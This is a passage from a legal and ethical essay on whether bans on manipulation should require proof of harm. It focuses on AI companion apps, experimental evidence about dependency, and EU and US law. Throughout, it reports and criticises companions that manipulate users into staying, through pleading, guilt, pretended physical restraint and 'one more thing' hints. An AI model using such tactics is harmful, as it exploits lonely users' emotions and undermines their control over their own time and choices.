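| Objects that the user has not answered it | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
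| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Neither did guilt, perhaps because few people feel they owe much to software they started using 15 minutes earlier. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

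This is good evidence of an effect on time, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. It is weaker evidence of an effect on people's choices, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody gave up a plan of their own by staying. The experiment also did not measure wellbeing, and the extra time was short. If the pleading reply adds 26 seconds every night, it takes up about 2.6 hours a year for each user, or 2.6 million hours a year for a company with a million users.

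When De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to another 1,137 people, pleading and pretended restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app. The hint, which had kept people longest, did not. Companies that care only about keeping customers therefore have some reason to drop the cruder replies and keep the hint.

The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* attributes the problem largely to advertising, which rewards companies for holding users' attention and making them too dependent to switch to a rival. The audit gives this plausible explanation only mixed support. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie responded manipulatively to more than half of the goodbyes, while Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that manipulated any. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to keep people attached.

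### Whether companions make people worse off

A harm threshold requires evidence about people's health, which is much less clear than the evidence about their time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

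That link is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

In the randomised part of the trial, by contrast, a design that held people's attention for longer did not clearly make them worse off. The researchers assigned some people to text and others to an emotionally expressive voice. The voice group talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the text group's 4.4 minutes. At the same level of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent, although heavy use appeared to cancel these advantages.

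*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing companionship itself. The study adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each version to some of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

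The warm versions made people more attached. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended and six points more interest in having an AI companion in future. But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a narrow margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, and the result for social health was similar. A large average harm or benefit over one month is therefore unlikely.

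Averages can hide people who react badly. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also discussed their emotions instead of politics. At the higher rate, a million users would include about 90,000 additional people with the pattern. The researchers classified trends in questionnaire answers and did not diagnose anyone, so these people would not necessarily be ill.

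Participants who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics had improved emotional health and discussing emotions had not changed it. Kirk and colleagues call this a possible opportunity cost. It would fit the AI Act's threshold poorly, because someone who misses an improvement is no worse off than before.

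A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either with the companion Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Participants who saw Replika as more human reported a bigger effect on their social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Many participants had no particular wish for a companion, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

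*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots had lower wellbeing, and statistically this link was mainly explained by spending less time with other people in person. The links were weak. A user who had started one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through continued use. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so a user may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the app.

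Other evidence is mixed too. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study of social media posts and interviews. Users felt supported by their companions and practised social situations with them, but also expressed more distress of several kinds after they started using the companions.

None of these studies could rule out rare but severe harm. If a companion seriously damaged the mental health of one user in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 people would include about two of them, too few to notice, but an app with 20 million users would harm 20,000. Those users are also likely to be unusual. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An authority that relied only on average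 effects could miss the people the AI Act is most likely to protect.

### A companion that pleads at bedtime

Suppose a 34-year-old man moves to Rotterdam for work, knows nobody there and pays €12 a month for an AI companion. Around eleven each night he writes that he is going to bed. The companion replies that it is frightened when he leaves and needs him to stay, and he usually stays another half hour. After eight months he is tired at work and rarely sees anyone, and his doctor diagnoses depression.

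The technique is probably the easiest element to establish under the AI Act. The companion's replies appeal to the user's sympathy just when he has decided to leave, although the companion has no fears or needs. If the company argued that the replies were incidental, its logs would record how regularly they appeared.

Material distortion is harder to prove, but possible. An authority would have to show that the pleading appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision and changed what he did. He stays half an hour longer on most nights, but he might have stayed anyway because he likes the company. The goodbye experiment would help show that pleading keeps people talking, although the extra 26 seconds is much less than half an hour.

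The case probably fails on harm. His depression is serious enough, but he also has a new job, no friends nearby and little sleep, any of which could have caused it. Even if the companion contributed, an authority would have to separate the effect of its pleading from the effects of everything else about it, including any comfort it gave him. If he were not depressed, the authority could more easily show that he lost time because of the pleading, but a series of late nights would probably not be significant harm.

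The authority does not have to prove that the pleading caused this man's depression if significant harm to other users is reasonably likely. Suppose the company had tested the pleading on 100,000 randomly chosen users, and 8% of them regularly chatted after one in the morning, compared with 6% of a similar group who received a polite goodbye. The pleading would have kept about 2,000 extra people up late. That would be good evidence of lost sleep, which can build up into harm to health. The authority would still need to obtain the company's data, along with medical evidence that users lost enough sleep to cause such harm.

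Under the UCPD, harm to his health does not matter, but the decision has to be transactional. Whether staying in a conversation counts is as uncertain as whether scrolling through a video feed does. The authority would have a much stronger case if the companion sent pleading messages when he tried to cancel his subscription, since ending a paid contract is plainly a transactional decision.

Pleading fits the directive's rules on aggressive practices fairly well. Authorities must consider the timing and persistence of pressure, and whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. If a man tells his AI companion every night that he has no friends, the company has that knowledge, at least in its records. The authority would have to show that the pressure significantly impaired the freedom of choice of the average consumer, or of the average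 member of a group the company targets. The company could reply that most people in the experiment simply repeated that they were leaving.

The UCPD's blacklist bans two older sales tricks that resemble these replies. Traders may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy, or give them the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. A companion that claims it will be lost without its user, or pretends to hold him by the arm, uses much the same pressure. But the entries concern buying and signing, so they do not clearly cover a user who only wants to end the conversation.

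If the man lived in Chicago, the FTC would find it hard to prove unfairness from the nightly pleading alone. Emotional harm does not ordinarily count as substantial injury, and the company would argue that he could have closed the app. The FTC would again have a better case against pleading that discourages cancellation. If it led 200,000 subscribers to pay for one more month at $12 each, they would lose $2.4 million.

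A deception claim might suit the nightly pleading better, because the FTC would not have to show a loss. The companion's claim that it is frightened is false, and it is material if it affects how long people use the product. It would be harder to show that reasonable users believe the claim, though the FTC needs only a significant minority of them to be misled. Most people know that a companion is software, and the company would compare the line to dialogue in a film. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm version raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about five points on a scale of 0 to 100, so continued use may weaken that defence.

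### Investigations and lawsuits

Authorities have so far acted against AI companions mainly on other grounds. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. The medical ethicist Theodoros Zarkos explains in a 2026 article on the EU Law Analysis blog that the authority examined how the company informed users, whether it had a legal basis for using their data and whether it kept children from using the app. The decision was not based on whether Replika made anyone dependent, and Zarkos warns against treating it as evidence that companions harm children's development.

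The FTC's inquiry could provide some of the missing evidence. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can demand this information without alleging a breach. If any of these companies has already measured how its chatbot's farewells affect users' sleep or mood, it might have to disclose the results.

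Private lawsuits have concerned much graver harm than lost time. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI after he became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those about defects in the app's design, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

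Nobody disputes the severity of a death, so the parties in such cases argue about cause and responsibility. A family may have thousands of messages, far more than most people have when they try to explain a suicide, but the messages cannot establish what the child would have done without the chatbot. The Florida case settled without deciding that question, so it gives later courts little guidance.

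In the US, eight state attorneys general have taken a different approach by suing OpenAI for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They sued on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints describe serious harm, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. But a claim that a company misled the public about safety can succeed without proof that the product caused a particular death. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users.

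The states' choice of defendant matters because a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss much of the use of AI for companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Reminders and crisis plans in New York and California

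Some legislatures have avoided the problem of proving harm by imposing specific duties on companion operators. Since November 2025, New York's companion law has required operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

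California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the companion must suggest a break at least every three hours and remind the user that it is not human. The operator's duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed, but someone who suffers an injury because of a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use companions more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. The earlier version would probably have covered the bedtime pleading, but the enacted law does not ban it.

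Reminders seem unlikely to help the man in Rotterdam, who already knows that his companion is software. Participants in the goodbye experiment also knew they were talking to software, and many were still polite to it. A reminder every three hours would also come too late for most of his conversations. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* suggests that legislators consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. People are most likely to form attachments in those conversations, but the companion would have to detect them.

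### Emotional dependency in the proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14(1)(a) would require providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships where these are likely to create emotional dependency. Zarkos explains that an authority would not first have to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or significant harm, all of which the AI Act requires.

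The proposal would not ban all human-like chatbots. A tutor with a name and a cheerful manner could be lawful if children were unlikely to become emotionally dependent on it. But Zarkos notes that the meanings of "likely" and "emotional dependency" remain open. If a 13-year-old is sad for an evening when her chatbot is unavailable, an authority could call that dependency or ordinary disappointment.

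Researchers could measure some of this, as Kirk and colleagues did when they asked adults how sad they felt at the end of conversations. Their results also suggest that regulators should look beyond extreme designs, because attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was only slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

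Evidence about teenagers is more limited. Zarkos describes an experiment with 284 pairs of teenagers and parents, in which the teenagers trusted a chatbot with a relational style more than one that was open about being an AI, and felt closer to it. On average, those who preferred the relational style reported more stress and had poorer family relationships. The experiment measured immediate reactions, so it does not show that the chatbot caused these problems or would lead to dependency.

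Article 14 contains several other duties:

- By default, a chatbot could not use what it learned from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions.
- Parents or guardians would control access for children under 13.
- A chatbot inside a social network, video service or online game could not switch on automatically or appear prominently, and minors could opt out at any time.
- Providers would have to test for risks to minors before release. Afterwards they would have to monitor harm, with an exception for very small and small companies.

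The rule on memory may be less effective than intended. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, and this made little difference to most of their results. The rule could still be a sensible precaution, because a child who confides in a chatbot for years may differ from adults who talk to one for a month. But it may also make a chatbot less useful to a child who wants to continue last week's maths lesson.

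Testing before release could be more valuable because it would require the company to look for dependency while it can still change the design, instead of leaving an authority to prove harm years later. The quality of the tests would matter a great deal. If dependency usually takes six months to develop, a two-week trial might miss it.

### Switching off a simulated relationship

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, on compulsive or excessive use, would let adults switch off features that simulate personal relationships. The man in Rotterdam would not have to show that his AI companion had made him ill, but he, or an authority acting for people like him, might have to show that the product encouraged excessive use.

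Lawyers' summaries differ on whether this right would apply to companions. Legal 500 reports that the proposal exempts traders covered by the KIDS Act, which would include companion providers. National Law Review describes a narrower exemption, only for matters that the KIDS Act regulates for the same services, such as addictive design aimed at minors. The narrower version makes more sense, because the KIDS Act protects only minors and a full exemption would leave adult users of companions without either protection.

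An off switch suits companions less well than it suits video services. Users can still watch videos after turning off autoplay, but turning off a companion's simulated relationship removes most of what they are paying for. Lonely users may be the least willing to do that. The Brussels Times reports that Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asks why the safer defaults proposed for children cannot also apply to adults. For companions, that would mean starting every new user with a plain chatbot and letting them turn the relationship on. Most people who had downloaded a companion would presumably do so at once.

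A separate setting to turn off pleading would be more useful, because people could keep the companion without the pressure to stay. The DFA's blacklist might make that setting unnecessary. It would ban shaming consumers for choices that do not benefit the business, and Lewis Silkin gives "We're sad to see you go" as an example. A companion that pleads with a departing user goes further. If the ban covers conversations as well as buttons and cancellation pages, an authority could prove a breach from the chat log alone. The ban would not stop a companion from hinting that it has one more thing to say, because that does not shame the user.

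The DFA's general rules could also treat loneliness differently than the AI Act does. According to Legal 500, the DFA's test for vulnerable groups would include people whose personal circumstances make them vulnerable, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. A court might decide that lonely people are such a group, and a company that advertises a friend who is always there could hardly claim that it had not foreseen having lonely customers. If so, the authority would judge the pleading by its likely effect on the average lonely user, but would still have to show that the pleading distorted an economic decision.

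## Reasons for requiring harm before banning manipulation

There are serious reasons to require harm before banning manipulation, even though the requirement has drawbacks. For example, an AI companion can plead with a lonely man every night for months without clearly breaching the AI Act, because an authority would struggle to prove that the pleading damaged his health.

The best-known reason is the harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to other people. Joel Feinberg developed the idea for criminal law in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, and wanted lawmakers to weigh its gravity and likelihood against the value of the conduct that causes it. On this view, a chatbot manipulating someone into taking a pleasant walk in the woods could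 not justify a fine, unless manipulation wrongs people even when they lose nothing.

However, the harm principle is about the reasons for passing a law, and a law can prevent harm without mentioning it. Running a red light is illegal even on an empty street, because the police could prevent far fewer crashes if they had to prove danger every time. A blacklist of sales tricks likewise bans them without requiring proof of harm in each case. Mill regarded selling to the public as a social act that society may regulate, and he accepted public control to prevent fraud.

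The case for making an authority prove harm each time therefore rests mostly on five main practical claims about companies, courts and regulators.

### 1. Every interface steers people

A ban on steering people that didn't require harm would cover ordinary design. Designers have to decide which button is bigger and which product comes first, and Hurwitz (2020) argues in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* that all design influences users, sometimes for the better and sometimes by accident. Offline, supermarkets put profitable impulse purchases by the till, and employers offer pleasant offices that also keep staff at work for longer. Hurwitz thinks the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, and wants authorities to use that law before anyone writes broader rules.

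But lawmakers can protect ordinary design without requiring harm. The UCPD's test is whether a practice distorts the average consumer's decision, and shops in the EU still advertise and put chocolate by the till. American law also draws a line based on technique. Dickinson explains in *Dark patterns on the web are designed to manipulate you* that it targets lies, misleading cues and coercive obstacles, and leaves alone many designs that are merely annoying or pushy. Dickinson accepts that the line is fuzzy, and thinks any law separating persuasion from deception will have this problem.

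A defender of harm thresholds can reply that the UCPD is manageable partly because it covers only trade, where people broadly agree on what an honest seller does. The AI Act covers any decision that an AI system might influence, and there is no comparable standard for how warmly a chatbot may describe a wood. This reply has some force, because every rule on manipulation needs a condition that excludes everyday influence. But that condition has to be harm only if the rule is very broad and nothing else in it excludes such influence.

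### 2. Manipulation is hard to define

Before the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the German digital industry association BVDW complained to it that existing definitions do not explain what makes a dark pattern "dark", or how it differs from accepted marketing (*Addressing dark patterns in a targeted manner*, 2025). Harm seems to offer courts a firmer standard. For example, a court can see from a bank statement that a woman who bought a broker's bond lost €14,000, without needing a theory of manipulation.

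BVDW would rather limit the ban to practices intended to deceive. It argues that a hungry shopper buying more food than planned is a case of individual weakness, not systematic abuse. But an intention test would not cover a chatbot that had learned to falsely claim that products were scarce without anyone at the company wanting it to.

A harm condition can also make a rule less clear, as a recent American case shows. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 bans businesses from using dark patterns to lead children to:

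- provide more personal information than the service could reasonably be expected to need;
- give up privacy protections; or
- do anything that the business knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law before it took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the dark patterns ban was probably too vague to be constitutional, and the court kept the whole ban on hold.

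The main problem was that the law did not make clear what counted as "material detriment". Smith observed that the term could mean anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings, and that one child's reaction might be enough for a breach. A business could owe up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation, or up to $25 million if it affected 10,000 children. California pointed out that the law defined "dark pattern", but Smith answered that the definition did not help a company tell one harm from another. The "reason to know" condition did not help either, because a company cannot know that it is causing material detriment if it does not know what the term covers.

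*Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, a comment by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that California could delete the vague terms and keep the ban on manipulation. The ruling leaves that possibility open, though the court did not decide whether the definition of a dark pattern would be clear enough without those terms. California could also keep a harm condition and make it more precise, for example by requiring a loss of at least $100. That would work for financial harm, but it is hard to set an equivalent figure for anxiety.

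Even if psychological harm were clearly defined, it would still be hard to prove. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on the AI Act that psychological harm is harder to measure than other kinds, and it can build up unseen. In its submission on the Digital Fairness Act, TikTok argued that the science of "digital addiction" is still evolving and that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*. TikTok is probably right about screen time, and if so, an authority can't establish harm just by counting hours.

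An effect on choices is often much easier to detect than harm. A study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the covert chatbot's in the e-book experiment, and could finish in a day. But if an AI companion raised the share of its users who develop depression from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase, and would probably have to follow them for months.

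Defenders of a harm threshold can point out that changing someone's choice isn't necessarily manipulation, since good advice does it too. An authority that has shown an effect must therefore still explain what was wrong with the technique. But the AI Act's harm threshold doesn't remove that task. It leaves any vagueness about manipulation in place and requires the authority to prove harm as well.

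A harm requirement avoids the problem of defining manipulation only when it replaces the test of which techniques were used. American unfairness law comes close to this, because the FTC can challenge a practice that causes injury people could not reasonably avoid, and it need not decide whether anyone manipulated them. This works well for unwanted charges but badly for emotional harm, which the FTC does not ordinarily count.

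If the difficulty is mainly proving harm, lawmakers can also shift the burden of proof to companies. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* proposes a list of borderline tactics that the law would presume unfair unless the company proved otherwise. A company that wanted to defend a countdown clock or a pleading farewell would then have to run and pay for the experiment itself, which is easier for a large platform than for a shop with three employees.

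### 3. Severe penalties call for narrow offences

In paragraph 57 of its guidelines, the European Commission gives two reasons for reading the AI Act's bans narrowly. The first is the size of the fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. The second is that breaches "interfere the most with the freedoms of others". This second reason is odd, since conduct that seriously interferes with people's freedom would seem to call for broad protection.

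The size of the fines is a better argument for requiring harm. Criminal courts often resolve doubts about a law's meaning in favour of the accused, and the same reasoning could apply to a fine of €700 million, which can hurt a company more than many criminal penalties would. The high threshold also protects developers who cannot fully predict what their systems will output.

Yet Article 5 contains other bans that carry the same maximum fine and do not require significant harm. One prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Another prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce the second ban, an authority does not have to show that an employee became ill or lost money.

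These bans instead describe the conduct fairly precisely. A company knows whether it is collecting pictures of faces, but it may not know whether its chatbot's enthusiasm is "purposefully manipulative". Companies facing severe penalties therefore need fair warning, which lawmakers can give by describing the technique precisely. If they cannot do so, a high harm threshold at least makes it clear that minor cases fall outside the ban.

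The EU has not applied this idea consistently. Article 25 of the DSA has an equally open ban on manipulating users, but no harm threshold. Its maximum fine for the same company would be €600 million. The extra €100 million under the AI Act seems a weak reason for such a different test. Authorities can also take harm into account by setting a fine below the maximum.

Another option is to give companies a chance to correct a breach. A company that has received a specific warning would have difficulty arguing that the rule was too vague to understand. California's law originally gave companies 90 days after a written notice to correct a breach, but courts blocked that provision along with a separate part of the law.

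### 4. Authorities should pursue the worst cases

Consumer authorities have small budgets, so a month spent on a misleading kettle leaves less time for fraudulent loans. Like DIGITALEUROPE, much of the industry asked for better enforcement in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents technology companies, wanted the Commission to clarify existing rules instead of adding new ones. EuroISPA's *Joint industry statement on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) asked for a higher threshold before lawmakers add any rule, so that new rules address only clearly identified gaps.

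These submissions are mainly arguments against new legislation, and a company could agree with them without wanting authorities to have to prove harm in each case. Still, a harm threshold would force authorities to concentrate on serious cases.

Requiring proof of harm would also make cases slower. Suppose an authority has 20 investigators, and proving significant harm takes four years of one investigator's time while proving a blacklisted practice takes a month. The authority could complete either 5 harm cases or 240 blacklist cases a year. The harm cases would be the better use of its staff only if each prevented more than 48 times as much damage as a blacklist case.

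EUobserver blames some of the delay on disputes over whether harm was "significant" enough, and gives TikTok as an example. The company launched a scheme that paid people for screen time while the Commission was already investigating its addictive design. The Commission opened a separate investigation, and TikTok quickly withdrew the scheme. By November 2025, that investigation was the only one of the Commission's four into TikTok to have reached a final decision, perhaps partly because a single new feature is much easier to withdraw than the design of a whole app.

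Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, wants the Digital Fairness Act to contain clear, practical rules that make enforcement easier. Its view deserves some weight because it has to enforce them. Authorities can also concentrate on serious cases without a statutory harm threshold. The FTC, for example, looks closely at whether to pursue deception about cheap, familiar products.

When enforcement is discretionary, a shop can't be sure that an authority will ignore its small mistake. Discretion also doesn't restrain private claimants. Under the UCPD, national law may let competitors go to court, and a rival might sue over a trivial error. But published enforcement priorities and modest penalties would solve most of these problems. A harm threshold would prevent an authority from acting even in an easy case that it could settle with one letter.

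### 5. Persuasion is speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a legislature could ban "manipulative" messages without showing that they harmed anyone, officials might use the ban against persuasion they disliked.

First Amendment protection depends on the kind of speech. False or misleading commercial claims have little, so a ban on inventing shortages is fairly safe from challenge. Berman argues in *Manipulative Marketing and the First Amendment* that the Supreme Court has become stricter only about laws that restrict informational advertising that isn't misleading. On that reading, a law against telling customers a product's true price would be very hard to defend, but a law against flattering customers because they are lonely might have a better chance, since flattery tells them nothing about the product.

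Repeated requests are a harder case. In an interview about "nagging" pop-ups for Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?*, the law professor Lior Strahilevitz said that the First Amendment generally protects asking questions. A video platform that asks a user nine times to try its other feed could rely on this protection, even though the ninth request gives him no new information.

Supporters of dark-pattern laws reply that the laws regulate design. CITP (2023), a technology policy centre at Princeton, argued in a brief for design researchers at an earlier stage of the California case that the ban affected speech only incidentally. This argument is convincing for a hidden cancel button but less so for a chatbot, whose design consists largely of the words it produces.

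Brookings' *The First Amendment can help stop dark patterns in campaign fundraising* notes that the courts have not settled the free speech issue. Political speech has stronger protection than advertising. In the NetChoice case, the trial judge found that the speech challenge to the dark patterns ban was unlikely to succeed, and the appeals court blocked the ban only for vagueness. Johnson, who had supported California in the design code case, writes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that in September 2025 the same court upheld California's separate law on social media addiction.

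A harm threshold could help a law survive a free-speech challenge by narrowing it and connecting it to a strong public interest. But a legislature can instead present evidence of harm when it passes the law, without making an authority prove harm in every case. A vague threshold can also make the law more vulnerable, because courts must apply the rule against vagueness especially strictly when a law affects speech, according to Smith. The free-speech argument for a threshold is strongest for American laws against truthful persuasion, particularly about politics, and gives almost no reason to require harm before banning a shop from lying about its stock.

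### How the penalty changes the answer

The arguments about everyday design, definition and speech apply whatever the size of the fine, so if they succeeded, they would support a harm threshold in every rule. But they show only that every rule needs clear limits, which a list of techniques or a distortion test can often provide. The argument from severe penalties is the best one for requiring harm specifically, but it applies only where the fine is heavy and the rule describes the conduct vaguely. Scarce resources justify setting priorities, whatever the penalty.

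Lawmakers could therefore attach the threshold to the penalty instead of the ban. An authority could order the company in Rotterdam's case to stop its companion from pleading at bedtime once the authority had shown that the pleading distorts people's decisions. It could impose a large fine only if the company disobeyed or significant harm was reasonably likely. However, the company could keep what it earned before the order. If pleading persuaded 50,000 people to pay €12 for one more month, that would be €600,000, so the authority would also need the power to make the company return the money.

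## Whether steering wrongs a person who loses nothing

Lawmakers may have practical reasons to ignore manipulation that leaves nobody worse off, even if it is wrong. Moral philosophy addresses whether it is wrong, and distinguishes harming people from wronging them. Harm leaves people worse off, while a wrong gives them a justified complaint about how someone treated them. The two usually go together, but a man who secretly reads his sister's diary and puts it back wrongs her even if nothing comes of it.

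The argument that manipulation can also wrong people without harming them has three steps:

1. Manipulation influences people by going around their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses.
2. People have a claim to govern their own choices, whether or not they choose well.
3. Manipulation can therefore wrong someone who ends up no worse off.

The first step needs an account of which influences are manipulative. Critics also dispute whether manipulation stops people from governing their own choices. The argument is hardest to apply to someone who doesn't care which option they get.

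### What makes influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They imagine a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends parades fine martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can weigh it, so if she gives in, the decision is still hers. Another group knows that she plans to spend the evening drinking and that she worries about her weight. They post articles about alcohol's calories where she will see them, without telling her why, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second group as manipulators, even though she would agree that they led her to a better decision.

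Secrecy helps explain why people feel like puppets when they discover they were steered. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people would also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the person has simply acted on bad reasons. On that view, an AI companion that openly pleads with its user not to go to bed is not manipulating him, which is hard to accept.

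In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks at the direction of the influence. Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what he regards as the ideal setting for the other person. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, largely through insinuation. Describing a famine vividly so that someone feels as concerned as the facts deserve is not manipulation, because it moves her emotions towards the ideal.

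This account covers an AI companion that pleads with users if someone designed it to make them feel guiltier than they should. It applies less clearly to a companion that learned to plead in training, because perhaps nobody intended that effect.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator disregards whether the method gives people reasons for what they do. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk speaks of indifference instead, because "careless" made readers think of lazy people rather than clever schemers. The idea suits software well. A shopping assistant trained only to complete sales will use whatever words achieve that, whether or not they give customers a good reason to buy. But the account may count too much as manipulation. A man who wears a smart suit to an interview also chooses it for its effect,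 and it gives the employer little reason to hire him.

None of these three accounts makes loss part of the definition of manipulation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill defines manipulation partly as something that typically, or probably, works against the person's self-interest.

### Why the method might matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people think manipulating someone for their own good can be wrong. This suggests that harm is not the only thing that can count against manipulation. For example, in the debate about "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to lead people to better choices, showing that a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

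Joseph Raz gives an influential explanation in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, which requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence from the will of others. Coercion violates that independence by interfering with people's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and, in Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". He adds that both have come to express contempt for the people subjected to them, whatever the consequences.

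Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can wrong a person who loses nothing, and even one who would have made the same choice anyway, because it interferes with how she decides. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants the result to reflect his own taste. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they call the damage to autonomy a "deeper, more insidious harm" than economic loss. "Wrong" is clearer than "harm" here, since their point is that people can have a complaint without any further loss.

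Noggle holds that manipulation is an affront to someone as a rational and moral being because it works against goals that such a being has, like believing what is true. The idea has some influence outside philosophy. Brenncke (2023) argues in *Regulating Dark Patterns* that EU law on dark patterns already rests on autonomy.

### A nap in someone else's bed

Arthur Ripstein gives a well-known example of a wrong without harm in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own clean sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace. You lose nothing and may never find out. Ripstein argues that the stranger has still wronged you, because you have the right to decide who uses your bed.

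A stranger's uninvited nap in someone's bed can wrong her without harming her, but the example doesn't show which influences on her decisions are wrong. Although her judgement is at least as much her own as her bed, influencing it doesn't always require permission, as entering her house normally does. Anyone may recommend a film to her or dress well to impress her without asking first.

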